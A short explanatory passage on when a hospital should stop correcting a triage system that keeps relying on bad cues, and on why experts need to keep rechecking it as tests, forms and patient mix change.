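Sometimes the hospital should stop correcting the system because the corrections are not working. If each round moves the system from one bad cue to another, or if the system becomes useless without the bad cue, the inputs probably lack the information the nurses use. More corrections of the same kind will not supply it. The hospital can record the missing information and start again, or restrict the system to patients for whom the recorded signs are enough.

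Experts need to keep correcting the system for as long as the work keeps changing. The pathologists were still adding rules after years of use, and a triage system will also need attention when the hospital changes its diagnostic tests or forms, or when its mix of patients changes. Any of these changes can alter what a cue means, so the hospital should recheck the system on new cases afterwards, even if nobody has complained.
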